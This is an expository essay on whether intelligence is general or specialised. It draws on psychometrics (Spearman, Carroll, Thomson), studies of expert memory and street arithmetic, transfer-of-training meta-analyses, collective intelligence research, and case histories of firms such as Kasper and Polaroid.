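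LeCun and Hassabis would still disagree even if they defined their terms the same way. Both accept that finite systems must specialise somewhat and that people can learn a great deal, but they differ over whether to aim for one broad system or for many specialists working together. The better strategy depends on how much useful tasks have in common and how much they interfere with each other, and the theorems don't specify either amount.

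### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills.

The proposal asks AI researchers to embrace specialisation, but it also demands great breadth, because a machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would be at least as general as any person. These demands conflict less if we separate the learner from what it learns, as Chollet does. A single broad learner could produce one specialised program for proteins and another for laundry. On that reading, SAI requires general learning but allows narrow skills, which makes it much closer to Chollet's position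 than the paper's title suggests.

The definition has two gaps. The first is that Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful". They describe the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards as largely separate from their argument, but whether a system qualifies depends on which tasks count as useful. Legg and Hutter's definition similarly depends on the choice of reference machine, and Chollet's on the choice of task values.

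The other gap is that speed of learning alone doesn't correct for prior knowledge. Chollet divides by prior knowledge as well as by experience, since a system may learn a task quickly only because it already knows most of the answer. A model trained on ten thousand board games would probably pick up the next one in minutes, but we couldn't tell from the time alone whether it was a fast learner or had met a very similar game before.

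## Tests and experiments on people

The middle claim, that strength in one domain does little to predict strength in another, fits poorly with the results of mental tests. People who score above average on one kind of test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests share no obvious content. The best evidence for the claim comes from experiments in which people become very good at one thing and then try something close to it.

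### How test scores rise together

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the marks of boys at a preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and added a test of how well they could tell musical notes apart. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and the test of pitch, to 0.83, between classics and French.

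Spearman concluded that one general factor ran through all six measures. If nothing else links two of them, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on that factor. In Spearman's data the loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music. The predicted correlation is therefore 0.84 between classics and French, and 0.49 between mathematics and music. The actual correlations were 0.83 and 0.51.

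Scores on different tests tend to rise together even when no teacher marks them, so the pattern isn't due only to things like a teacher's good opinion of a pupil. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and also found a general factor. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

That is enough to refute the middle claim for these tests, but it leaves a lot of room for unevenness. People who score high on one test will usually score above average on another, but often not as high. Suppose the factor accounts for 45 percent of the differences on each of two tests, and the tests share nothing else. Their correlation is then 0.45. On the usual IQ scale, the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who score 130 on one test will average 100 +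 0.45 × 30 = 113.5 on the other, but their scores will vary widely, and about one in six will score below 100.

Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had already separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which they acquire through education and experience. Psychologists later combined the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, whose categories some researchers now use to grade AI systems. Versions differ in how many broad abilities they list, but most include these:

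| Broad ability | A typical task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Finding the rule behind a series of shapes |
| Crystallised knowledge | Explaining what a word means |
| Short-term or working memory | Repeating a list of digits backwards |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Recalling pairs of words learnt earlier |
| Visual processing | Imagining how an object looks from behind |
| Auditory processing | Picking out the separate sounds in a word |
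| Processing speed | Crossing out every matching symbol on a page |

Two tests of the same broad ability usually correlate more closely than two tests of different ones. For example, a person's vocabulary predicts their general knowledge better than their skill at rotating shapes, though it predicts both to some extent. Horn accepted the broad abilities but never accepted that a single general ability contributed to them all.

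### What the general factor might be

Spearman thought the factor might reflect a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Others have looked for a single cause in the speed or efficiency of the brain. On any such theory, the tests correlate because they all measure the same thing to some extent.

Another English psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that the correlations do not require a single ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, and a person's strength in one is no guide to their strength in any other. One test draws on 60 of them at random and another on 50. The tests will share about 30 processes, so the correlation between them will be about 30/√(60 × 50) = 0.55. This equals √0.6 × √0.5, a product of one number for each test, which is the form that Spearman's theory predicts, with loadings of 0.77 and 0.71. The correlations therefore cannot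 show whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They argue that nearly every kind of test uses the processes for directing attention and keeping a goal in mind, whereas fewer use the processes for handling words or shapes. Weak attention can also limit performance even when a person's other abilities are strong. Someone who loses track of the question will get a verbal puzzle wrong despite an excellent vocabulary, and a spatial puzzle wrong for the same reason.

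Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other to grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. A simplified version has two abilities, each of which grows to its own limit K plus a fifth of the other ability's level:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁

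Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.2K₂)/0.96 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.2K₁)/0.96, so each ability depends on both limits. If the limits are uncorrelated across the population and have equal variance, the abilities will correlate at 0.4/1.04 = 0.38, even though there was no general ability at the start.

The middle claim fails under all of these accounts, since it concerns only whether one score predicts another. The accounts differ more in what they imply about training. If abilities strengthen one another, improving one should eventually improve the rest. If tests merely share processes, training on one task helps with others only when it improves a process they also use. If there is one underlying ability, practising a single test may not change it.

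### Whether the pattern weakens among the most able

Spearman reported in 1927 that test scores had an average correlation of 0.78 among children with intellectual disabilities but only 0.47 among other children. He suspected a law of diminishing returns, in which the more general ability people have, the less it affects their performance. Process overlap theory would explain this, because attention less often limits able people's performance, so their scores depend more on their particular strengths.

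Later studies have given mixed results, partly because the effect is easy to produce by accident. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50 in the whole population. Among people in the top tenth on one of them, the correlation is only about 0.23, because their scores on that test differ so little. A test that is too easy for able people also weakens the correlation among them. Anyone who studies only eminent scientists or chess champions should therefore expect weak correlations, even if the law of diminishing returns is false.

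### Expert memory

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner a series of chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position on an empty board. For positions from real games with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and nobody placed more than a few correctly.

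Evidently the master did not have a better memory for objects on a board. Chase and Simon thought he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item. Simon and Fernand Gobet later found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards. This fits the same explanation, since a few familiar groups will turn up by chance.

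The experiment compared people who were already different, so it could not show how practice had changed any of them. K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon addressed this limitation in 1980 by training Faloon himself, a student with an average memory. Chase and Ericsson later thanked him as one of their expert subjects in *Skill and Working Memory* (1982). He listened to digits, one per second, and tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. Over about 230 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to 79.

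Faloon was a keen runner, and he had learnt to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, and he stored groups of times in an order he could retrace. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span was only six or seven. His short-term memory capacity had apparently not grown, and his method for storing digits did not help him with letters.

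Other experts also exceed the usual memory limits only with material from their own field. Chase and Ericsson note that mental calculators' skill typically lets them repeat two or three times as many digits as other people, as a side-effect, and that expert telegraphers can lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message.

A second runner learnt Faloon's method and also greatly increased his span, so the result did not depend on some peculiarity of Faloon's. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more people, with average spans for digits and words, who learnt to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits. They turned the digits into historical dates or objects and placed these along an imaginary route. Ordinary people can apparently acquire an extraordinary memory for digits, which is evidence that people can learn a wide range of skills but that the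 skills they acquire are narrow.

### Arithmetic in the street and at school

Skill at memorising random digits does not carry over to other tasks, which is perhaps unsurprising for such an unusual skill. Arithmetic is a fairer test of whether skills carry over, because schools teach it on the assumption that pupils will use it everywhere.

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods in the streets and markets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers first posed as customers and asked the children 63 questions about real or possible purchases. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test with pencil and paper. Across the five children, the tests contained 38 bare sums and 61 word problems, based on numbers each child had already handled correctly at the stall.

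The children got 98.2 percent of the questions right at the stall, 73.7 percent of the word problems, and 36.8 percent of the bare sums. One 12-year-old worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from three, which cost 105, then adding 30 and 5 to reach 140. When asked for 35 × 4 on paper, he multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20 and carried the 2, but he added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4, and wrote 200. Many of the errors came from muddling the steps of school methods in this way, and Carraher and colleagues found no sign that the children checked whether a written answer was plausible.

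The coconuts themselves did not make the arithmetic easier, since seeing three coconuts does not help a child work out that they cost 105. The researchers reversed some calculations or moved a decimal point for the formal test, but this did not make the test harder, because the children did slightly better on the altered questions than on the unaltered ones. The study's weakness is its sample of five children. The gap between the stall and the bare sums was statistically significant, but the gap between the stall and the word problems was not.

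Forty years later, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a far larger scale. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, they tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children at nearby schools who had never sold anything.

The work began with 201 market children in Kolkata. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, an earlier paper on this group by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, describes the method. Three pairs of researchers in turn posed as shoppers and bought two items in awkward amounts, so that the child could not rely on a remembered price. If the child's total was wrong, the shoppers asked for a second calculation without saying where the mistake was. They then overpaid and waited for the change. One purchase, according to MIT News' *Study in India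 shows kids use different math skills at work*, was 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The total was 37 rupees, and the change from a 200-rupee note was 163 rupees.

By the second try, the children were right 95 to 98 percent of the time. But on a standard Indian school test, only 54 percent could solve two subtractions with two-digit numbers, and 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. Most of the children were in school, and nearly all had been at some point.

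These figures exaggerate the contrast a little. The shoppers allowed a second attempt, while the school test required two correct subtractions out of two. The researchers also excluded 84 of the 285 children they approached, whose data were incomplete, and the remaining children had done better at the stall than those excluded. But the gap is too large for these details to explain. The children could also price goods they did not sell, such as oil and rice, so they were not relying on memorised prices. In the full study, Banerjee and colleagues found that neither help from others nor the stress of an unfamiliar format accounted for the difference.

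The new study's most important addition was the comparison in the other direction. The researchers tested 200 pupils from 17 schools in Delhi, and 96 percent could solve typical school problems with pencil, paper and unlimited time. In a pretend market, still with paper and unlimited time, only 60 percent succeeded. Another experiment in Delhi gave both groups similar problems, with these results in MIT News' account:

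| Problem | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Market transaction, limited time, no paper | 85% correct | 10% correct |
| Subtraction and division on paper | 45% correct | 59% correct |
| Word problem about buying two vegetables, no aids | about 33% correct | under 1% correct |

Each group did better on its own kind of problem, but the market children's advantage at market sums was far larger than the schoolchildren's at written ones. The groups also used different methods. To multiply 490 by 20, a market child might subtract 10 × 20 from 500 × 20, a strategy Duflo described to The Hechinger Report. Schoolchildren tended to write out a long multiplication, and Banerjee thought they had "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it".

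Nobody randomly assigned these children to a market stall or a classroom. In the Kolkata group, 28 percent had dropped out of school, compared with 2 percent of children of similar age in rural West Bengal, so the market children may have been weaker at schoolwork before they sold anything. The comparison between groups therefore cannot show exactly what the market taught them, and Duflo told The Hechinger Report that she did not know how they had learnt to calculate so fast. But pre-existing differences between the groups cannot explain why the same child fails on paper at an operation she performs correctly at work.

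The study also shows more about how well the children did in each setting than about whether the same children did best in both. Nearly every child got nearly every market transaction right, so the scores are too close together to show whether the best sellers were also the best at school sums, though they may well have been. The results do refute the idea that competence at arithmetic in one setting guarantees competence in another when the operations are the same.

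The arithmetic people use in their trade is not completely separate from the arithmetic taught in school. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Geoffrey Saxe reports that young candy sellers in Brazil who had been to school used some limited aspects of school mathematics in their trade.

### Training in chess, music and memory

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as geometry and calculus, from far transfer, between skills with little in common, such as chess and mathematics. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. If they were right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

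Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent on average than other people, so some researchers have thought that learning chess or music makes children more intelligent. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) tested this by combining the results of many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working memory exercises. On average, the trained children improved by a small to moderate amount on tests of thinking or schoolwork, but the effects were smaller in higher-quality experiments. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer, in which training in one area improves skills in a very different one, rarely occurs.

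The most important feature of a good experiment on chess lessons is an active control group, which does something else new and interesting. Children who get special lessons may try harder on the next test because someone has taken an interest in them. If the control group carries on as usual, researchers cannot separate this extra effort from the effect of chess. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports an experiment with 233 primary-school children in which one group learnt chess for 25 hours, another learnt draughts and a third had no extra lessons. Afterwards the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they solved mathematical problems.

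In *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, Sala and Gobet (2020) examined 54 studies with almost 7,000 children. Music lessons seemed to raise other skills by about a fifth of a standard deviation, equivalent to 3 IQ points, but only in studies that had no active control group and did not allocate children at random. In the better-designed studies, the effect was close to zero.

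In a study that pooled several earlier meta-analyses, exercises for working memory improved performance on similar memory tasks, but there was no good evidence that they improved reasoning or language. These exercises ought to be the most promising case, because so many tasks use working memory. The study covered children and adults with and without learning difficulties, and is described in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a 2024 article on brain training for athletes.

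The question is still open. A 2022 reanalysis by Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann supported a real effect of music, and Ronny Scherer and colleagues reported in 2019 that learning to program improved other skills. Programming arguably has more in common with mathematics than chess does, so the programming result might be fairly near transfer.

If chess does not make people cleverer, chess masters must be more intelligent mostly because intelligent people are more likely to take up the game and succeed at it. Two abilities can therefore correlate even when practising one does not improve the other. A master's rating may help predict his aptitude for law, even though his years of chess have not improved that aptitude.

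### Whether schooling raises general ability

School is the largest training programme that people go through, and it seems to raise scores on intelligence tests. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, the data covered more than 600,000 people and indicated a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of education.

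The estimated gain depends on the method. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the three main estimates. Comparisons of children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off date suggest a gain of 5.23 points from starting a year earlier. Studies of changes in the law that kept pupils at school for longer suggest 2.06 points a year, and studies of higher education suggest 1.20.

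The figure for higher education is the least certain. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people who had the same score on an earlier test but then studied for different lengths of time. Since no test is perfectly reliable, a future university student who scored 110 is more likely to have scored below their usual level than someone with the same score who was about to leave education. The student will therefore tend to do better on the next test even if university doesn't raise scores.

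Studies of compulsory schooling laws avoid most of this problem, because pupils do not choose when a law changes. Norway raised compulsory education from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different areas made the change at different times. More than 100,000 men took an intelligence test when they entered military service at 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 points on average.

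A rise in every score could be the sum of many small cases of near transfer, which would make it consistent with the failure of chess and music lessons. A school year contains perhaps a thousand hours of teaching, forty times as much as the chess experiment, and schools teach many of the things that intelligence tests require. Pupils learn words, handle numbers, classify things and practise working alone on unfamiliar questions.

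*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tried to distinguish between these possibilities with data on 1,091 Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. Those with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted. The best statistical model connected education directly to particular skills, without going through the general factor. The study covered one group of people with one kind of model, and the participants had chosen how long to study, but it shows why a broad improvement in scores need not reflect an improvement in a single ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* is more open to broader effects, arguing that schools mainly train knowledge but that their demands on memory and reasoning could strengthen those abilities too.

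This evidence counts against the strongest form of the idea that abilities help each other grow. If improving one ability readily improved the rest, good experiments on chess, music and memory should have found larger gains in other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues could reply that the links are weak and need years to take effect, so schooling could produce gains that a few months of lessons would not. Thomson's account explains the results more easily. On this account, Faloon's training gave him a new process for coding digits, which no other test happened to need.

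### Savants

Savants have the most uneven abilities of any people. They have a serious disability, often autism, and one skill far above their general level. Some can name the day of the week for any date across several centuries. Others can draw a street from memory after seeing it once, or play back a long piece of music.

The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who knew fifteen or more languages, though not all of them well. He scored between 42 and 76 on tests of non-verbal reasoning and could not look after himself. His case is a counterexample to the idea that all mental abilities must rise and fall together, and it suggests that a talent for learning languages depends less on general reasoning than most people assume.

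Researchers study savants because they are unusual, so even fifty cases chosen this way cannot show how abilities correlate in the population. If two abilities correlate at 0.45 among millions of people, some people will still be very good at one and very bad at the other. An often-quoted estimate that one in ten autistic people has a savant skill came from a survey of parents, who may not have agreed about what was remarkable.

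Case reports also rarely record how a skill developed. Someone who spent hours a day with calendars might learn calendar calculation through practice, much as Faloon learnt to memorise digits. A year has only 14 possible calendars, seven for ordinary years and seven for leap years, and they repeat in a regular pattern. Savants show that a person can excel at one skill while struggling with others, but they don't show how often this happens or whether an inborn talent was responsible.

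### Shared aptitude and separate skills

Much of the apparent conflict between the tests and the experiments disappears if a person's aptitude for learning is broadly similar across domains but practice improves mainly the skill practised. In a very crude model, skill equals aptitude multiplied by hours of practice. Ana has an aptitude of 2 for everything, and Ben has an aptitude of 1. If both spend 10 hours on chess and 10 on law, Ana scores 20 at each and Ben scores 10, so the better lawyer is also the better chess player. If Ana instead spends 18 hours on law and 2 on chess, while Ben does the reverse, she scores 36 at law and 4 at chess, and he scores 2 at law and 18 at chess. Ben is now much better at chess, although Ana could match him with half his practice.

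Intelligence tests resemble the first situation. They mostly use tasks that people of the same age and country have practised to a similar extent, or hardly at all, so differences in aptitude show up in every score. The market children and the school children were in the second situation, since each group had spent thousands of hours practising different things. The chess master and Faloon were in the second situation too.

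The middle claim is therefore false of people's aptitudes, at least for the abilities that tests cover, but it can be true of their current skills. An employer choosing a trainee can reasonably treat good results in an unrelated subject as a good sign, but someone who needs a contract checked tomorrow should look for a person who has checked contracts before.

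## Groups and organisations

Researchers can test groups much as they test people, by giving them several tasks and checking whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. Small groups in laboratories show this pattern, though more weakly than individuals usually do. Firms and government agencies are harder to compare because each has spent years practising a different kind of work. Most of the evidence about them comes from histories of particular organisations.

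### Whether good teams are good at everything

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) assigned 699 people at random to groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, thought up ideas, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer.

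All ten correlations among the five tasks were positive, with an average of 0.28. A general factor of group performance accounted for 43 percent of the differences between groups, and the next factor for 18 percent. The figure of 43 percent is an average over very different tasks, as squaring each task's correlation with the factor shows:

| Task | Correlation with the group factor | Share of differences explained |
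|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral judgement | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

The figure also depends on the number of tasks. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of the variation in scores. When r is 0.28, this is 42 percent for five tasks and 32 percent for twenty. Five completely unrelated tasks would still give 20 percent. A stricter method, which counts only the variation the tasks share, gave 31 percent in the first study and 35 percent in the second.

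A correlation of 0.28 is mild evidence against the middle claim. If group scores were on the same scale as IQ, groups that scored 130 on one task would average about 108 on another, compared with 113.5 for individuals in the earlier example. The factor predicted draughts better, with a correlation of 0.52, although typing alone correlated with draughts at 0.44.

Over both studies, the group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average score on an individual intelligence test (0.15) and with the best member's score (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse (−0.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference. Groups with more women did better (0.23), apparently in large part because the women were better at reading emotions.

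Random grouping makes the members' intelligence look less important than it is. The average intelligence of randomly formed groups of three varies only 58 percent as much as the intelligence of individuals, so few groups are very clever or very slow. In the second study, 63 people did an architectural design task alone, and their test scores correlated with their results at 0.33. If average intelligence mattered just as much to groups of three, and everything else varied as much among groups as among individuals, the correlation would fall to about 0.20. Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 for groups doing the same task, which was not statistically significant. This low correlation does not mean that a firm's choice between a team of strong candidates and a team of weak ones is unimportant.

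### The dispute over the group factor

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) later combined 22 studies by the same research team, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the factor accounted for 44 percent of the differences. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked, how a group worked together was the best predictor of the factor, about twice as important as members' individual skill.

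*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers outside Woolley's circle. Woolley and her associates reproduced the factor each time they tried, but all the independent attempts failed at least in part. In one independent experiment, 86 groups communicated online and did three tasks. The first factor accounted for 42 percent of the differences in performance, compared with the 33 percent that three unrelated tasks would give, and it hardly predicted performance on a later task (0.07).

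In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined six of the published samples and objected that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, as the figures for brainstorming and moral judgement illustrate. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried, which would produce a correlation even if ability played no part. If scores on two tasks were unrelated, except that one group in ten made no effort and scored two standard deviations lower on both, the correlation across all the groups would be 0.26, almost exactly the average that Riedl and colleagues reported.

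That calculation shows only that low effort could produce the pattern. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation and that their critics had misread the evidence about individual tasks. It is also debatable whether effort should count as an artefact, since a team that never tries will do badly on every task, and an employer would want to know that.

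Bates and Gupta (2016) made a different objection in *Smart groups of smart people*. They also found a general factor, but attributed about 80 percent of the differences between groups to the members' intelligence. A correlation of 0.15 would account for only about 2 percent. Part of this gap is due to method, because Bates and Gupta's figure comes from a model that tries to remove random error from the group scores, while the 0.15 is a simple correlation.

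The choice of tasks probably explains more. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), a small study of 29 groups, found that members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual puzzles, which closely resemble an individual intelligence test, but at only 0.24 with its total score over five tasks. Clever members evidently help a group most on tasks like those in intelligence tests. Tasks such as making moral judgements and planning shopping also require the members to agree.

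Rowe, Hattie and Munro thought two factors described their groups better than one, but 29 groups are too few to settle the question. Woolley's own team has since moved towards a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with the same number of groups and found that the best fit was a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. This resembles John Carroll's layered model of individual abilities, and it allows a group to be good overall but noticeably better at remembering than at reasoning.

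The claim that social skill matters is less well supported. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found no significant relationship between group performance and members' ability to read emotions, turn-taking or the proportion of women. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, point out that the test of reading emotions from eyes also measures vocabulary, so it may partly measure ordinary intelligence.

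Whatever its cause, the group factor describes people who mostly had no long history of working together on the tasks. They had no machinery, customers or departments. An established company has all of these, which can make it extremely good at one task and surprisingly bad at a very similar one.

### A small gap between a mask and a wafer

The best-documented case is the industry that makes machines for printing circuits on computer chips. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied why its leading firms kept losing their position after changes that looked minor. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected the costs and sales of every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986.

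The machines, called photolithographic aligners, copy a pattern onto a wafer, a thin slice of silicon with a coating that changes chemically in light. The aligner holds a patterned mask over the wafer, a little like a stencil, and shines a lamp through the gaps. The manufacturer can then strip away the exposed coating to leave the pattern. One chip may need up to twenty rounds of this, and each layer has to line up with the last.

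In the earliest commercial aligners, the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners, introduced in 1973, left a small gap between them. This made the mask's shadow slightly less sharp, but more of the chips worked. The lamp, the mask and the alignment system relied on the same principles as before.

The change from contact to proximity aligners made one component, the gap-setting mechanism, far more important. In a contact aligner, this mechanism separates the mask from the wafer only while the operator lines them up, so it need not be very precise. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask at a precise height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on how it is joined to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

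Kasper Instruments was in an excellent position to make such a machine. By 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and in five years its engineers had reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five. It was also the first company to sell a contact aligner that could work with a gap. But its engineers treated this feature as a routine extension of the existing product and only slightly changed the gap-setting mechanism, which was not accurate or stable enough.

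Kasper's staff blamed many of the problems customers reported on errors in processing the wafers. Such errors had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners, so the diagnosis was reasonable, but it stopped the engineers from examining the mechanism. Canon then released a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism. A team at Kasper judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines and concluded it was merely a copy. Customers rarely used Kasper's machines with the gap, sales declined, and the company left the industry in 1981.

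Other leaders lost their position in similar ways. Perkin-Elmer dominated the next generation of machines, scanners, which projected an image of the mask onto the wafer. Its engineers correctly forecast how the separate parts of a rival machine, the stepper, would improve, but missed how the improvements would work together. GCA took the lead with the stepper, which exposed the wafer one small area at a time, and then lost it to Nikon's improved version. GCA's staff also called the Nikon machine a copy at first.

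The table gives the leading firms' shares of all sales in each generation up to 1986, after adjustment for inflation.

| Generation | Largest share | Other leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt, 44% | Kasper, 17% |
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10%; Canon, 9%; Kasper, 7% |
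| Second steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

No firm came first twice, so leading in one generation was a poor guide to leading in the next. This supports the middle claim less strongly than it seems to, because market shares exaggerate differences in skill. If one machine is 5 percent better than another at the same price, nearly every customer may buy it, and the runner-up's share will collapse even though its engineers are almost as good. All these firms were also far better at making aligners than a manufacturer chosen at random, so the history shows unevenness only among the best firms in one narrow field.

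### How an organisation chart stores knowledge

Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of components from knowledge of how the components fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. An architectural innovation links existing components in a new way, so knowledge of the components remains useful but some architectural knowledge becomes obsolete.

Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. Once the basic design has settled, the company sets up one group for blades and another for motors. The speed of the motor affects the shape of the blade, so the two groups report to the same manager and meet every week. New employees who attend these meetings do not have to discover this link for themselves.

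People in each group also learn what they can ignore. The designers of the controls find that they need to know how powerful the motor is but not what it is made of, so they stop asking. When a fan is too noisy, the engineers first try whatever worked last time, perhaps adjusting the fit between the motor and its housing. These habits save a lot of time as long as the design stays the same.

Now the company decides to make a small portable fan. The fan still needs a blade, a motor and controls, and the company has experts in all three. But in a small fan the weight of the housing may affect the blade, and none of the weekly meetings cover that. The company keeps discussing the same questions as before, and nobody notices the omission until the prototype fails. Central air conditioning would be harder to build, but people would more easily recognise it as a new kind of product because the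 company would obviously need experts in refrigerants.

GCA had almost exactly this problem. It organised its engineers by component, and they were very good at improving components. Nikon's advantage came largely from how it integrated the optical system with the rest of the machine, and almost no one at GCA was responsible for that integration.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but Kasper's failure probably had other causes too. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that the firm also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and went through several changes of senior management. With those difficulties, it might have failed even if it had held the right meetings.

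### Polaroid's digital camera

In 2000, Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti described a different kind of failure at Polaroid, the inventor of instant photography. The company began work on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 it was spending 42 percent of its research and development budget on digital imaging. By 1992 it had a working prototype of a camera with a much higher resolution than most rival products. It did not sell such a camera until 1996, when about forty other firms were already in the market.

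Polaroid therefore had the technical knowledge that Kasper lacked, but its senior managers' belief about how the company made money held it back. Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and earned its profits on film, as a razor company does on blades, and a digital camera used no film. Someone who worked on the project told Tripsas and Gavetti that executives dismissed a 38 percent profit margin because they could get 70 percent on film. The managers also assumed that customers would always want a printed photograph.

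A measure that rewards an existing business can mislead people who follow it carefully. Suppose a company earns $70 million a year from film, on sales of $100 million, and could earn another $19 million from digital cameras, on sales of $50 million. Adding the cameras would raise total profit to $89 million but lower the average profit margin from 70 to 59 percent, so a manager judged on that margin would refuse them. If digital photography then destroys the market for film, the company will have neither business.

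Polaroid was also not used to developing products quickly or manufacturing electronics cheaply. Few companies that made early digital cameras earned much from them, so a prompt launch might only have delayed Polaroid's bankruptcy in 2001. The case still shows that an organisation can have a skill and fail to use it, which a test of the engineers alone would not detect. In the 1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with radios made under licence from RCA.

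### Why success makes change harder

In a 1988 review of how organisations learn, Barbara Levitt and James March argued that organisations store experience in routines, by which they meant rules, procedures, technologies and customary ways of doing things. A routine can outlast everyone who helped devise it, so people can follow it without knowing the reason for it.

This is usually an advantage, but Henderson and Clark describe a case where conditions changed. In the 1970s, a carmaker's engineers used their standard methods to design a bonnet from a new, lighter steel, and in tests it shook in time with the engine. They then found that the methods had always worked for ordinary steel, although nobody quite knew why.

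Levitt and March also described the competency trap, in which people get so good at an inferior method that a better one never seems worth adopting. Suppose a factory makes 10 units an hour with its old method. A new method yields 6 units an hour in the first month and improves by one unit an hour each month, up to 16. After a month's trial, the manager compares 6 units with 10 and goes back to the old method. If she had persisted, the new method would have matched the old one in the fifth month and made up all the lost production by the end of the ninth.

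A new firm with no experience of either method might make 5 units an hour with the old one and 6 with the new one, so it would choose the new one at once, without needing more talent or foresight than the established firm. The trap gets harder to escape because each month of practice with the old method raises the output that the new one has to match.

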